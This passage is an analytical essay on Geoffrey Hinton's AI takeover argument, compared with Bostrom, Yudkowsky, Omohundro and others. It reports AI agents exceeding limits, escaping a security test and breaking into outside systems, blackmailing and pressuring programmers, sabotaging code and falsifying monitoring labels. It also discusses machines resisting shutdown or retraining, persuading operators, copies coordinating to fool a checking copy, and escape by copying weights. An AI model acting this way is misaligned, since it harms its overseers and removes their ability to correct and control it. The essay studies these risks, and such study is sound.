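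The evidence from 2026 is harder to explain as confusion. The UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests with seven models and found unauthorised actions on the internet in ten of the tests, as Rzeczpospolita's *Nikt nie wie, co się wydarzy* reported in August. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In one case it invented people to pressure the real programmers in charge of a software project, whereas the blackmail test had involved only fictional victims. A July list of Anthropic's research also includes case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

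That same summer, OpenAI disclosed that agents in a security test, with the usual safeguards off, had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton sees this as a warning of worse to come, while critics quoted by Infobae say the agents only followed instructions and that he is treating them as human. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called the summer's rogue agents amoral rather than evil, and said they were "just trying to complete their goals" (CNN's *Godfather of AI: Brace for more rogue AIs*, 2026). His description is close to what Hinton predicts, but in all these cases the agents overstepped limits to finish a task, and none shows an agent building up power for later use.

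### What competition selects for

Hinton thinks that AI systems competing for resources would undergo a kind of natural selection. Whichever got the most computing power would become the smartest, which would help it get more. Even a small advantage would compound. If a system started with 1 per cent of the computing power and its holdings grew 10 per cent faster each month than everyone else's, it would have about half after four years.

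This argument assumes that the systems themselves decide which of them get computing power. At present, companies and their customers decide, and they prefer systems that are useful and obedient. Anthropic had a commercial reason to stop the blackmail, because no business wants an email assistant that blackmails its managers. Selection also requires variation, which thousands of identical copies don't provide. The competition is between a few companies' models, and each new version depends on engineers' choices.

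However, customers pay for agents that finish long jobs without asking for help, and a more persistent agent may also be more likely to get around restrictions. In a November 2026 interview with Channel 4 News, reported in the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*, Hinton complained that companies were making their systems ever more determined to achieve their goals. He has also said that people should design these beings deliberately rather than leave their design to "the invisible hand of economic competition" (CEO Interviews). The premise is more convincing as a claim about companies racing each other, which have less time to find and correct bad tendencies, than about evolution among machines.

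### Could the less intelligent stay in charge?

Hinton's last premise generalises from very few cases. Politicians routinely direct scientists who are cleverer than they are, though he could answer that these differences in intelligence are small. Where the difference is large, as between people and frogs, the less intelligent side had no part in shaping the other's goals. People, however, will choose how future machines are trained. This control over training would help them less if they made a mistake and the machine could already resist correction.

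Hinton told Zhao that trying to switch off a smarter machine would fail because the machine would talk its operator out of it. It could warn, for instance, that the electricity would stop and people would starve. He compared this to Donald Trump bringing about the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 by talking, without going there himself. At EmTech, he said machines can learn to persuade people from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli.

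There is good evidence that language models can be persuasive. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that when GPT-4 had a few personal facts about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in 64 per cent of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Knowing how to manipulate people does not mean a model is inclined to do it, just as a fraud investigator knows how frauds work without being inclined to commit them. Hinton wants developers to choose training texts more carefully and to leave out material like the diaries of serial killers. But manipulation is also common in ordinary fiction, and a model that had never read about it would be worse at spotting scams.

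The operator in Hinton's example might also be right to leave the machine on, because switching it off could cause a disaster if people had let it run the power grid. Companies can guard against persuasion by requiring several people to agree, or by keeping the operator from talking to the machine, but neither measure makes it safe to switch off a machine that society depends on.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, doubts that AI could lead to human extinction. In his June 2023 letter *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) accepted that AI carries risks such as bias, job losses and concentration of power, but wrote: "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction." He later tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone by giving it a pretend command for starting a nuclear war and telling it to cut carbon emissions. GPT-4 never used the command to meet that goal, but it was also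 far too weak to be the kind of system Hinton fears.

Hinton later named some routes in the Channel 4 interview, mentioning new viruses and access to nuclear weapons. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, he expects a smaller disaster within a year or so, perhaps a huge power cut or a week without a working financial system, and thinks people could recover from it. This only partly answers Ng's challenge, because Hinton has named weapons that could kill a great many people but has not explained step by step how a machine would use them to kill everyone. His claim about control does not depend on that explanation, though, since people could permanently lose control without going extinct.

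### Do shared weights make escape more likely?

Identical copies could coordinate more easily than people can. Suppose two agents want to meet without communicating first, and there are ten possible places. If they choose at random, they will match one time in ten. If they are copies of a model that picks the same place 90 per cent of the time, they will match at least 81 per cent of the time. This similarity is a particular problem if a company uses one copy to check another's work, because the checker is likely to miss the same errors and might respond to the same hidden signals.

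Copies with the same weights don't necessarily have the same goals. Many of a chatbot's goals come from its instructions, so two copies negotiating for a buyer and a seller work against each other. Because the weights stay fixed while the copies are in use, the copies have to coordinate by sending messages, which people can often read.

Being restorable also changes an agent's interest in survival. Hinton told the EmTech audience that people had built immortal beings: "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us." If an agent expects its owners to restart it unchanged, a shutdown only delays its goal. With a 95 per cent chance of a restart, the expected loss is about a twentieth of the loss from a permanent shutdown, plus the delay. An agent might even sacrifice one copy to help the rest. In an October 2026 interview quoted by the Bangladeshi newspaper *Ajker Patrika*, Hinton listed agents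 that sacrifice themselves for the common good among the things people had recently dismissed as far-fetched.

An agent has less reason to protect any one machine if its weights are also stored elsewhere, and developers can make use of this. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, partly because some models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. But an agent can't pursue its goal if nobody runs its stored weights again, and storage doesn't prevent retraining, which can change the goal itself. An agent that protects itself in order to achieve its goal therefore has more reason to resist retraining than an overnight shutdown. Copying also gives a digital system a means of escape that no person has. If one copy runs on a computer outside its owners' control, switching off the original does not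 stop the copy.

### A mother and her baby

For two years after leaving Google, Hinton had no solution to offer. In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts". He had long cited a baby and its mother as the one exception to his rule about intelligence and control, and now treated them as a model. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me", he said, as Fortune (2025) reported. Hinton thinks people should aim for a machine that could take over but doesn't want to, because it cares more about them than about itself. He sees no hope in the alternative that technology executives imagine, a superintelligent assistant that takes their orders.

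When asked whether a machine with maternal instincts could rewrite its code to remove them, Hinton told Zhao that most mothers would refuse to have those instincts turned off because they know the baby would suffer. Instrumental convergence would help people in this case, since an agent that cares about them has a reason to keep caring. It would also have a reason to keep any mistakes in how it cares. If a rogue machine appeared anyway, Hinton would rely on other AI mothers to restrain it.

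TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are* quotes a post in which LeCun called Hinton's proposal a "simplified version" of his own. LeCun sees hardwired objectives as the machine equivalent of instincts. But one of his two main guardrails is submission to humans, whereas mothers constantly overrule their babies for the babies' own good. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to Hinton's proposal on these grounds in 2025, saying that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Babies also grow up and take charge of their lives, which people would never do under Hinton's proposal.

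Real mothers are a less reliable model than Hinton suggests. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented how mothers in many species, including humans, neglect or abandon infants when conditions are bad. Mothers also tend to put their own children before other people's, whereas an AI mother would have billions of children who disagree. Hinton raised the same difficulty about AI alignment in general, comparing it to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. Cybernetic Forests' *Thoughts on Hinton* rejects the premise that machines that want control are about to arrive, and criticizes people for accepting it on his word alone.

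The biggest gap is that nobody knows how to build such a machine. When someone asked Hinton in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he replied, "Not really." Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tried part of the idea in a small simulated world, with the network as a child that first has to learn to care. Thirsty people ask for water, and the network can serve them or earn reward from a task of its own. Sometimes the water is poisoned and must be replaced before it is served. If two steps remain before the deadline, the network has to replace the water immediately and serve it on the next step, because carrying on with its own task would leave too little time to help. It must therefore judge each action partly by what it will still be able to do afterwards.

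Balogh proved that if a learner's objective and inputs don't depend on what happens to another person, it learns the same behaviour whatever counts as harm. Someone therefore has to add concern for that person from outside. Balogh used a fixed definition of harm, a learned judgement of which actions are acceptable, and a veto on the rest. Networks with these safeguards caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. The veto matters because a fixed penalty can fail. If harming someone loses the learner 10 points, a reward of 11 outweighs the penalty. LeCun's guardrails could fail in the same way if designers made them penalties instead of absolute limits.

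This world had only 27 kinds of situation, and the guarantees held only while the network's learning couldn't change the veto. Balogh has no general result on whether a network that could remove the veto would keep it. Hinton's proposal depends on the answer, because he expects the machines to be able to change their own code.

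## Had Bostrom and Yudkowsky already made this argument?

Hinton told Zhao that most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts turned off. Yudkowsky (2006) had made much the same argument about AI in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes. He wrote that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. He argued that, likewise, an AI that could rewrite its goals would not necessarily want to.

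Most of Hinton's points about control were in print well before 2023, and so was a general version of his point about copies sharing what they learn. His points about backpropagation and GPT-4 were not in the older arguments.

### The intelligence explosion

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both drew on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture about an early kind of neural network, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once people built a machine good enough to design a better one. He thought it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

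Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, and people would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quote this passage but end their quotations just before the condition.

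Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, which people would teach much as they teach a child. That is closer to the technology Hinton worries about than most later writing on the subject is. But Good also thought designers would first need to understand the brain or human thought better, which is close to the belief Hinton gave up in 2023.

Good even made a rough version of Hinton's comparison of how much people and machines know. He wrote that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime. At the 100 bits Hinton allows for a sentence, that is a billion bits, the same as Landauer's later estimate. Good concluded only that a machine could easily store as much. He was more impressed by how well people recall things, and thought this would be harder to match.

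Chalmers divided the argument into three premises: there will be AI as intelligent as people, then AI more intelligent than any person, and then AI far beyond that. To support the second, he introduced the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Simulating a human brain isn't extendible in itself, since a more accurate simulation is no cleverer than the brain it copies. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Chalmers therefore had a reason to expect trained machines to overtake people without claiming that they learn better than brains. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 30 years.

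Chalmers's third premise requires the gains to continue. He gives an example in which they shrink, with a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leading to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total increase would never pass about 21 per cent. If every generation gained 10 per cent instead, the 49th would be 100 times as intelligent as the starting point, assuming that intelligence can be measured on such a scale, which Chalmers admits is open to doubt.

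Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the output doubled every two minutes. If a few of the neutrons had not come out after a delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same *k*. The speed of an intelligence explosion would likewise depend on both how much each round of improvement achieved and how long it took. An AI could rewrite its software much faster than anyone could build a new chip factory.

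Nobody had measured *k* for AI, and Yudkowsky presented its value as an open problem. He also doubted that anyone could work out when an intelligence explosion would occur.

### Drives and values

An intelligence explosion would produce very capable machines but wouldn't determine what they did. In a 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky called overlooking this the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. His example is someone who concludes that because a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them, without asking whether the machine would want to build any.

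The computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to describe the drives that almost any such machine would have. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because then it could play no more games. More computers would help it play better, so it will try to break into other machines and copy itself. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Unlike AlphaZero, this robot can plan actions in the world, and Omohundro thought the result would be the same whether engineers built it from neural networks or anything else. But in *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

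This is the reasoning behind Hinton's fifth step, but Omohundro added a claim about rationality that Hinton doesn't use. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It could travel in circles forever, spending money without ending up better off. Omohundro argued that a self-improving machine would find and remove such faults until it resembled the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, with clearly defined goals that it protected from change. Hinton's agent only has to notice that control is useful. This is a weaker assumption, and it fits language models better, since their preferences often depend on how someone words a question.

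By 2013 Yudkowsky was summarising the debate in four theses, which included the intelligence explosion, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. His argument for orthogonality was that if a program can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips, then connecting its answers to a robot's motors produces an agent that pursues paperclips, however clever the program is. Under instrumental convergence, an AI doesn't have to hate people to harm them, because "you are made of atoms that it can use for something else".

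The remaining thesis, the complexity of value, has no counterpart among Hinton's six steps. People care about happiness, freedom, beauty, justice and much else, and nothing guarantees that these reduce to one another. An instruction such as "make humans happy" leaves most of them out, and a powerful machine that followed it exactly could do terrible things. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed teaching machines to recognise human happiness from faces and voices and rewarding them for producing it. Yudkowsky objected in the 2006 chapter that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces.

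Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, and Yudkowsky's own discussion of goals made the same separation. Hibbard's objection to the terms was reasonable, but the problem Yudkowsky described doesn't depend on the algorithm. Thorstad's agent with the bucket over its head made the same kind of mistake.

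### Bostrom's case for catastrophe

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined these ideas into one argument. He listed five subgoals that would help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He then described how one machine might gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for a lead large enough for complete world domination.

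Whether a machine could get such a lead depends on how fast it improves. Bostrom put this as a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort put into improving the system / difficulty of improving it

At first, people supply the effort to improve an AI system. Once the system does most of that work, the effort grows with its intelligence. If its intelligence doubles and the work gets no harder, it improves twice as fast. Suppose two companies are six months apart. The second stays close behind if the change from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 20 years, but if it takes a week, the first has a superintelligence long before the second has anything like it.

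*Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article by Luke Muehlhauser and Bostrom, describes another way the change could be sudden. If the right algorithms take a long time to find while computers keep getting cheaper, a lot of spare computing power may be available when someone finds them. Today's language models leave a similar surplus because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Sixteen processors can run a copy of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, so the hardware that trained it could then run about 1,000 copies.

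Bostrom's reason for thinking a superintelligence would be in charge resembles Hinton's sixth step. He wrote that gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends on what people do. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2006 with lions and wolves, which people defeated with inventions instead of teeth and claws. He also argued that the range of intelligence from a village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on the range from amoeba to human, which is close to Hinton's comparison of people with frogs.

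### Ten advantages of digital minds

None of this depends on how digital machines differ from brains. Bostrom separately listed ten advantages that digital machines have over brains, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the list.

Five of them concern hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals inside a computer can travel at the speed of light, its parts don't have to fit in a skull, it can store more, and it doesn't tire or age as a brain does. Bostrom cited the same billion-bit estimate of human memory, and remarked that people take in information so slowly that they may never fill their brains. He concluded only that machines could store more and retrieve it faster, whereas Hinton later concluded that they have a better way of learning.

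The software advantages are editability, duplicability, goal coordination, memory sharing, and the ability to add new mental modules, such as one for perceiving computer code as directly as people perceive shapes. Four of these are relevant to Hinton's first step.

Bostrom's point about memory sharing is the closest to Hinton's argument. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of an AI that synchronise their databases, so that each knows everything any of them learned in the previous hour. Hinton's example of 10,000 people who automatically know whatever one of them has learnt is almost the same idea. Bostrom also saw that the copies would need a common format, so direct sharing would not work between arbitrary machines or between the first computer simulations of human brains. In Hinton's version, the copies have a common format because their weights are identical.

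Synchronising databases is different from averaging the weights of neural networks. Suppose one copy of a system learns the code to a door and another learns that a patient is allergic to penicillin. If each fact is a separate record, both copies can store both facts. A neural network instead spreads each fact over many weights, and each weight helps with many facts. If learning the door code moves one weight from 1 to 2 in the first copy, and the second copy leaves that weight at 1, the average is 1.5 and half the change is lost. Averaging works in training because the copies take small steps from the same starting point and share often, so the changes add up over many rounds.

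Bostrom's version has one advantage over Hinton's in that it works while the copies are in use. Companies can already give many copies of a chatbot access to the same written notes, so each copy can look up what the others record. Notes work well for facts such as door codes and allergies, but much less well for skills such as diagnosing a rash.

Duplicability means that owners can copy a trained mind in full, whereas a human baby inherits none of what its parents learned. Pooling knowledge requires duplicability, but copying alone isn't enough, because each copy then learns separately. Goal coordination means that the copies share a goal. Bostrom thought such a "copy clan" would avoid the quarrels that trouble human groups, even if its members never exchanged information.

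Editability has the least in common with weight sharing. Bostrom's example was adding neurons to one area of a simulated brain to see what happens. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) imagined a mind that makes thousands or even millions of altered copies of itself, tests them, and deletes those that are no better. This resembles the evolution by small mutations that Hinton contrasts with backpropagation. Yudkowsky also thought machines would be easier to improve than brains, which he called "giant masses of undocumented spaghetti code". Trained networks have turned out to be much like that too, because engineers can read every weight but mostly can't tell what it does.

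Sotala's survey lists other advantages of copying. Raising an American child to 18 cost between $216,000 and $252,000, while another copy of a trained digital mind would cost only the hardware to run it. He estimated that a mind that broke into as many home computers as the best malware of the time had could run 12,000 copies of itself. The copies might not mind if someone deleted a few of them, so they could cooperate without the selfishness that weakens human groups. They would also misunderstand one another less, because they would share the same concepts.

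On the transfer of skills, Sotala suggested that a mind that had mastered a skill could give it to all the others as a self-contained module. He said this would require skills to come in modules. A neural network doesn't keep its skills in separate places, but something like his idea still works. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues trained copies of a network on different tasks and recorded how much each copy's weights had changed. When they added the changes from several tasks to the original weights, they got one network that could do all the tasks reasonably well. As with averaging, the copies had to start from the same weights.

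Neither Bostrom's list nor Sotala's survey mentions averaging gradients, although engineers were already doing something very similar. In 2012 Jeff Dean and colleagues at Google described training many copies of a network on different data, with each copy sending its gradients to a shared set of weights. Bostrom and Sotala were trying to cover every kind of digital mind, including simulated brains, so they had little reason to discuss one training method. Hinton added the observation that the fastest-improving systems of his time already had the advantage Bostrom and Sotala had described in general terms.

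Hinton also gave memory sharing more weight than Bostrom, for whom it was one of ten advantages. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Bostrom and Carl Shulman used the speed of digital minds and the ease of copying them for a different purpose, as grounds for asking what people might owe such minds.

How much sharing helps depends partly on what limits progress. Readers of *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, argued about this. One of them, Phil Goetz, had estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He thought this was because scientists can't keep up with one another's work. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. If Goetz is right, copies that know everything any of them has learned would have a huge advantage over human science, whereas if his critics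 are right, the copies would duplicate less work but still face the same hard problems.

### The six steps compared

| Hinton's step and his ground for it | Bostrom in 2014 | Yudkowsky in 2006 and 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copies share what they learn, because they can average their gradients or weights | Yes, but by synchronising databases | Not a main ground; he relied on self-improvement |
| 2. Backpropagation may learn better than the brain, because models hold more knowledge in fewer connections | No; he expected better algorithms but did not single this one out | No; he compared early faith in it to alchemy |
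| 3. The remaining gap is small, because GPT-4 can already reason | No; no such model existed | No; no such model existed |
| 4. Machines will overtake people, probably soon, because of steps 1 to 3 | Yes, because hardware and software have so much room to improve; surveys he cited gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 | Yes, because AI could improve itself; he gave no date |
| 5. Machines will seek control, because it helps with most goals | Yes, on the same ground | Yes, on the same ground |
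| 6. People may be unable to control them, because the less intelligent rarely control the more intelligent | Yes, because the first superintelligence could gain a decisive lead | Yes, because human power comes from intelligence and AI could improve faster than people can react |

Hinton's claim about control therefore matches earlier arguments, including in some details. He warned that a machine could persuade people not to shut it down. Chalmers had argued in 2010 that a superintelligence with access to human texts could easily model human psychology and persuade people to release it from a sealed virtual world. Yudkowsky had tested this idea in 2002 by playing a confined AI in text conversations, and he persuaded the first two people to let him out.

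Bostrom and Yudkowsky had not made Hinton's claims about backpropagation and GPT-4, but he was not alone in his view of GPT-4. In March 2023, several weeks before Hinton left Google, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published a paper arguing that the model could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence. The claim that backpropagation may be better than the brain's learning method is more distinctively Hinton's, and it has the weakest support of his three grounds.

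Hinton's judgement about neural networks was much better than Yudkowsky's. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that early researchers who expected layered networks trained by backpropagation to be intelligent were thinking more like alchemists than engineers, because they had no account of why their method should work. Networks of this general kind now prove theorems, though nobody has a full account of why they work so well. But Yudkowsky gave a fair description of how companies came to build language models when he warned in the same chapter that AI might come from a gradual accumulation of working algorithms, put together by people who did not understand the result and assumed that it would be friendly.

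### Yudkowsky and Soares on trained networks

By 2025 Yudkowsky had rebuilt his case around the technology he once doubted. That September, he and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe modern AI as grown rather than designed. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights, but not what the finished weights do.

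Hinton uses backpropagation to explain why machines would become so capable, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares use the training process to explain why people would lose control of them. They argue that training rewards behaviour, and that many different inner goals can produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour later. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but supply almost no energy. Yudkowsky's earlier work treated writing down human values as the main difficulty. On their newer account, the main difficulty is that nobody knows how to train a machine to hold those values, even if someone could state them perfectly.

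The book also covers digital advantages, including the speed of transistors and how easily people can copy a trained AI. These advantages help explain why people would lose a conflict with AI, but the book's argument doesn't depend on machines learning better than brains. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider a machine just as dangerous if it learned less from each example than a person does but still ended up more capable.

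### What Hinton's version does without

Hinton's argument of May 2023 did not involve an intelligence explosion, although he later said that machines might escape control by rewriting their own code. He expected machines to overtake people because they learn well and share what they learn, which could happen even if human engineers did all the designing. His argument therefore avoids a premise that many people reject. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the purpose of their institute as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks an explosion has a 20 per cent chance of happening can't give a catastrophe that requires one a higher chance than that, but could give a higher chance to the catastrophe Hinton described.

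The older writers relied less on a sudden intelligence explosion than their critics often suppose. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 summary of his views, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if the process took two years instead of a week. Sotala thought that sudden takeovers may have received too much attention, and that digital minds developing over decades would also be dangerous. The takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book hardly involves an explosion. Their fictional AI, Sable, puts off making itself much more intelligent until it has defeated humanity, because it can't be sure that a smarter version would keep its goals.

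Unlike Bostrom, Hinton also didn't assume that a single system would win. Many systems could compete, and people could lose control to them collectively. This makes the argument easier to accept in a world with several leading AI companies, but it leaves out Bostrom's explanation of how machines would overcome opposition, including from rival machines. Tarsney's account of power suggests that an agent surrounded by strong competitors may do better to leave things as they are.

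The missing premise about values is more serious. In Hinton's fifth step, machines have a reason to seek control, but a machine with the right goals would either use that control well or give it back when people asked. The conclusion that people should fear such machines also requires the premise that developers may fail to give them the right goals. Yudkowsky defended that premise at length. Although Hinton has talked elsewhere about how hard alignment is, he takes the premise for granted in his six steps, so his argument is shorter than Yudkowsky's on this point but no stronger.

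Leaving out the intelligence explosion also weakens Hinton's argument. In Bostrom's account, people get only one chance, because the first superintelligence would be beyond correction before anyone had studied a weaker one. If progress takes years, developers can find and fix faults in weaker models, as Anthropic did with the blackmail. They might still fail, since a fix may not carry over to a more capable model and a race leaves little time to check. But Hinton's argument gives less reason than Bostrom's to think failure is likely, which fits the 10 to 20 per cent chance that Hinton later gave it.

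## How did Hinton come to his view, and who influenced him?

A person can come up with an idea independently even if others had it first, as Hinton's collaborator David Rumelhart did with backpropagation. In 2018 Hinton told Ford, in *Architects of Intelligence*, that several people had invented versions of the method before Rumelhart came up with it in 1981, and that most of them had worked independently.

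The record suggests that Hinton's reasons for thinking digital networks learn better than brains came mostly from his own research, but that other people may have influenced his claim about control. Others had made that claim before 2023, and Hinton had met Bostrom eight years before he left Google. He could still have reached it independently, as Rumelhart did with backpropagation.

### The meeting with Bostrom in 2015

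In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote talk at an AI conference at the Royal Society in London. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before, also spoke. Khatchadourian, a reporter who was profiling Bostrom for the *New Yorker*, followed him there and described the day in *The Doomsday Invention* (2015).

Bostrom asked the audience to consider the danger of building an AI without thinking about its ethical design. A man objected that people can't even control computer worms and would end up working with AI, or for it, without necessarily containing it. Bostrom replied that people tended to think the problem was either probably hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself. He complained that both views implied nobody needed to make an effort now.

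As the conference wound down, Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton said he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

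Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, he said, but less intelligent things do not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones.

This is the sixth step of his 2023 argument, including its one exception. So Hinton already believed before 2023 that machines more intelligent than people would be hard to control. He had also apparently listened to Bostrom's talk, since his remark about the hopeless camp echoes Bostrom's reply to the man in the audience.

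It is harder to tell whether he got the point from Bostrom. Bostrom usually compared people with gorillas, while Hinton compared parents with children, and the idea is simple enough to occur to many people. Alan Turing, whom Hinton had admired since childhood, had already predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control, in a passage the New Statesman quoted. Hinton had also met the idea in fiction. He told Rothman that when he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, it didn't bother him that the world-destroying machine was a neural network. He was pleased to see the technology portrayed as promising.

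Hinton's 2015 remark gave a reason to think people would lose a struggle for control, but no reason why a machine would start one. He also thought the danger was a long way off. On 30 May 2023 Lambert, who was profiling him for the *New Statesman*, asked why a date of 2070 had not been alarming enough. Hinton answered that he cares much more about what will happen in his children's lifetime than about what happens later, and that this is "just how people are". His two children would be about 80 in 2070, so the date was not clearly beyond their lifetimes. But it was the earliest he could imagine, and for much of his career he had thought of neural networks as a project that might succeed a century later.

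### What he believed in 2018

Three years after the conference, Ford asked Hinton when a machine might hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person. Hinton gave a much wider range of dates this time. He thought there was a reasonable chance it would happen in between ten and 100 years, and a very small chance it would happen before the end of the next decade. The two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, because in 2015 he had been talking about AI in general, but by 2018 he was no longer ruling out any date before 2070.

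But he was not more worried. He told Ford that two threats to human existence were much bigger than AI: global nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student in a molecular biology lab making a virus that is very contagious, very lethal and slow to cause symptoms. He said people should worry about those, "not ultra-intelligent systems". When Ford asked about the risks of AI itself, Hinton's fears, as in 2015, were about what people would do with the technology. He talked about weapons that kill without a person's decision, the manipulation of voters, and a social system that might give all the gains to the richest 1 per cent.

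The same interview contains much of what became his argument about copies. He told Ford that people cannot give one another their connection strengths, and that these would be useless anyway in a brain with different connections. He also predicted that very advanced intelligence would require communities of AI systems, because one system could not see enough data. Many systems would have to divide up the data and share what they learned.

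Hinton therefore already believed that brains can't share weights and that many machines together can learn from more data than one. But he compared the machines to people, who know most things because others worked them out and taught them. "I think it'll be like that with artificial intelligence too", he said. He did not mention that identical copies of a network could average their gradients instead of teaching each other, although Google, where he worked, had been training networks in a similar way since 2012. He almost certainly knew the method but had not yet seen it as an advantage that brains could never have.

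Hinton came to this view only after working on analog hardware. He told Toronto Life (*Rage Against the Machine*) that in this work his AI got worse as it became more like a brain. Bostrom had listed memory sharing among the advantages of digital minds in 2014, but Hinton reached his view without relying on that list. His own ideas had been moving in that direction since at least 2018, and in his last project at Google he had to compare digital networks with brains.

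### The first months of 2023

Hinton dates his alarm to the beginning of 2023. He told Nicholas Thompson in the Digital Watch interview that by about March he was talking to other people who were scared, and that they encouraged him to go public. He named one of them, Roger Grosse, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto who also worked for Anthropic. Lambert puts Hinton's first approach to Grosse in February. According to Grosse, Hinton emailed to say he was concerned about the rate of progress and thought there was a good chance of "ending humanity in the next 20 years".

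So Hinton was already frightened when he wrote to Grosse. Lambert reports that Hinton credits their conversation with encouraging him to leave Google and speak out, and Toronto Life also reports that Grosse urged him to speak. Grosse gave Lambert different reasons for his own concern. He had noticed that language models improved very regularly as companies added data and computing power, and he thought their remaining faults were matters of degree. He did not mention copies that pool what they learn.

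The date of Hinton's resignation is uncertain. Lambert gives 31 March, but Hinton told Galanos (2024), who interviewed him for a history of AI at the University of Edinburgh, that he left at the end of April. He may have given notice on one date and finished on the other. He also told Galanos that he had concentrated on the threat to human existence because many people dismissed it as science fiction, while they already recognised AI's other dangers. He therefore emphasised it partly because he thought the public needed to hear about it, and his emphasis doesn't show that he thought the other dangers less likely.

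The fifth step of his argument, that machines will seek control because it helps with almost any goal, is the one he is most likely to have taken from other people. He did not mention it to Khatchadourian in 2015, or to Ford in 2018 when Ford asked about the risks of AI. In March 2023 CBS News asked him whether he was worried about systems much smarter than people. He said he was, a bit, but then talked about political systems and what Vladimir Putin might do with AI. On 3 May, at the EmTech conference, he explained how a machine that sets its own subgoals would come to want more control.

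Between those two appearances, Hinton had been talking to researchers who had known the argument for years, so he could plausibly have learned it from them. But the reasoning is short, and someone who asked what a clever machine would do if people let it choose its own methods could work it out in an afternoon. Hinton may also have thought of it earlier and not mentioned it.

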